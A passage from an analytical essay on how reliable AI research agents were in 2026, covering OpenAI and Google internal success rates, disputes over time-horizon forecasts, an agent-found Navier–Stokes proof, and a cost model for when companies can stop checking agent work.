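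OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not account for the whole improvement. For example, if agents did only the two kinds of work above, raising the share of monitoring from zero to 39% would lift the overall success rate from 25% to 46% without any change in the models. OpenAI's September post reports a notable increase in monitoring between January and August, measured by the amount of text agents produced, but it also reports that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate.

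Agents can also be useful on tasks they can't finish alone. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to have the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). People who can steer an agent and reject its bad work apparently value it highly even when it fails more than half of its long tasks alone. This fits the Princeton group's view that unreliability does less harm when AI augments human work.

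How much agents work is weaker evidence of progress. Agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday in mid-August, and about 5.7 in October. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown a matching increase in scientific output. Researchers ran more experiments, but they also had more computing power.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, reaches a more cautious conclusion about the company's own research. It finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end, though some components are becoming automated while people remain involved.

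### Six models on Epoch AI's own work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. When staff graded the work by hand against the employee standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

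On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These problems look more like limits on ability than occasional lapses, so better consistency alone wouldn't fix them. Running a model many times and letting it choose the best result might not help either, because the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

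The same two models ranked in the opposite order on Google DeepMind's elementary questions, with GPT-6.2 Astra well ahead. For this pair, at least, the floor on easy questions poorly predicted performance on messy professional work.

### Whether forecasts overstate what agents can do

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that agents can handle. Naam compares the 80% time horizons implied by OpenAI's and Google's internal data with estimates made by converting a model's score on Epoch's index into a METR horizon. The table shows how many times longer the forecasts are.

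| Forecast of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal work | Compared with Google's internal work |
|---|---|---|
| Index estimate for the same models | 33 times | 41 times |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress | 111 times | 114 times |
| Index estimate for the best model on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict.

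OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The next table is based on fitting METR's logistic curve through the two rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range of lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result is close to Naam's 12 minutes. On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. If so, OpenAI's agents became much better at finishing long tasks some of the time but only slightly more reliable on short ones. But the 80% figures come from extending the curve far beyond the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if it were 37%,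 the horizon would be 10 minutes.

#### Objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam lists is that Epoch's index may be the wrong basis for the estimates. This objection is strongest against the 26.7-hour figure, since METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable even at a 50% success rate. It is weaker against the 33-fold gap, because only an enormous conversion error could explain that, and the reasonable alternatives to METR's curve at most doubled its 80% horizons. The gap more likely exists because METR chose tasks a program can grade, and real research is messier. That would support Naam's argument.

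Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which compare the best model from any company with work done at OpenAI and Google. It can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare estimates and results for the same models. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures. Epoch AI's test gives some support for an Anthropic lead, but Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the staff standard on every task.

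The third objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible, perhaps because the idea behind them doesn't work. Nobody could reach an 80% success rate if a quarter of the tasks were impossible. We can estimate the effect by removing a share of tasks from OpenAI's October figures. If 20% of tasks in both groups were impossible, the 80% horizon on the others would be 44 minutes instead of 16. If 40% were impossible, it would be nearly two and a half hours, still well below the six to seven hours that the index estimates imply for the same models. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Measuring how often skilled people finish the same tasks would help settle this.

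A large gap can mean a fairly short delay if horizons grow exponentially. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 22 months at METR's rate of one every 131 days. If the gap stayed constant, forecasts based on benchmarks would be roughly two years early for real work. Naam's more serious argument is that the gap is widening. His evidence covers only four months, during which OpenAI's researchers may also have changed what they delegated.

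### When one success is enough

Reliability matters much less when results are easy to check. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that the proof shows the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer checked the proof, so it didn't matter how many of the agents' attempts had failed. Agents that each had a 0.03% chance of success would score close to zero on a reliability test, but if 10,000 of them worked separately, the chance of at least one proof would be 95%.

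Credit for the proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence of what agents can discover by themselves.

Checking is harder when a proof isn't fully formal. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and that it revised fourteen others.

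#### Which parts of AI research are like this

AI research includes work that resembles proving theorems and work that resembles unattended customer service.

| Work | How people can tell whether it succeeded | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Making existing code faster | Timing and tests give a quick answer | Ceiling |
| Finding better training methods | Small experiments give a noisy answer | Ceiling, plus repeat experiments |
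| Monitoring a training run | A missed fault may come to light days later | Floor |
| Changing live systems | Some faults appear only in use | Floor |
| Choosing a research direction | The answer may take months | Judgment, which neither score measures well |

Agents at OpenAI do best at monitoring, but monitoring also requires high reliability. If a 79% success rate meant that an agent missed about one fault in five, nobody could safely let it monitor an expensive training run unsupervised.

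For new ideas, a model's ceiling matters more than its floor, because one good idea can make up for many bad ones if researchers can tell them apart by experiment. People interviewed at OpenAI credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about agents' research judgment and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI.

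Experiments are less dependable than proof checkers, though. Suppose one proposed idea in 100 helps, and every good idea passes a small experiment, but so do 5% of the bad ones. Only 17% of the ideas that pass would be good. Of those that also pass a second, independent experiment, 80% would be good. Agents that produce more ideas therefore create more checking work. Some effects also appear only in training runs too large to repeat.

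#### What this means for forecasts

If most of AI research were like the Navier–Stokes problem, a higher ceiling and more computing power could speed it up greatly, however often agents failed. If much of it needs a high floor or good judgment, people will limit the pace. Suppose agents do a share $s$ of the work $g$ times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

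$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/g}$$

If agents do half the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would only double the pace, unless they also took over some of the other half. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence, and that the gains may not carry over to work with less clear goals.

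Forecasters draw very different conclusions from such evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Naam's data, from 11 days later, suggest a longer wait. The estimate and Naam's data could both be right about current AI, because agents can speed up research through work that is easy to check while their 80% horizons on delegated tasks remain short.

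### When people can stop checking

A small calculation shows why a modest gain in reliability can have a large economic effect. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and checking an agent's version takes 15. If the check finds a mistake, the person does the task from scratch. A mistake that nobody catches costs 20 hours of work to put right. With a failure rate of $q$, and checks that catch every mistake, the human time per task in minutes is

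$$\text{with checking: } 15+60q \qquad\qquad \text{without checking: } 1200q$$

The two are equal when $q$ is about 1.3%, so the company should stop checking once the agent succeeds more than 98.7% of the time.

| Success rate | Human time with checking | Human time without checking | Tasks per hour of human work, using the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 minutes | 600 minutes | 1.3 |
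| 90% | 21 minutes | 120 minutes | 2.9 |
| 98% | 16.2 minutes | 24 minutes | 3.7 |
| 99% | 15.6 minutes | 12 minutes | 5 |
| 99.9% | 15.1 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 50 |

Raising reliability from 50% to 98% less than triples the amount of work done per hour of human time, because checking takes at least 15 minutes however good the agent is. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the work done per hour by ten. One more percentage point of reliability saves 36 seconds per task below the threshold and 12 minutes above it.

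The threshold depends on the cost of checking $c$, the cost of an undetected mistake $L$ and the cost of redoing the task $m$:

$$q^* = \frac{c}{L-m}$$

The Princeton researchers' call for 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy is therefore about right when an undetected mistake costs roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as a check. Much ordinary work has a far lower threshold.

Gradual economic effects so far are weak evidence that future effects will also be gradual. An agent could improve for years while people still checked all its work, then become much more valuable after a gain of one or two points that hardly showed on a benchmark. Across the whole economy the change would probably be smoother, because tasks differ in how reliable an agent must be before people can stop checking. Each company would also need evidence that its agent was reliable enough. By the rule of three, showing a failure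 rate below 1.3% takes about 230 runs without a failure.

Companies can also lower the threshold by redesigning the work. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey compares agents' work to the O-ring model in economics, in which one weak step can ruin the whole product. Coey expects that until AI's worst-case performance exceeds the human level, companies may have strong incentives to make jobs less messy and easier to divide up. In the example above, if a company made the agent's actions easy to reverse, so that an undetected mistake wasted 2 hours instead of 20, it could stop checking at a success rate of 75%.
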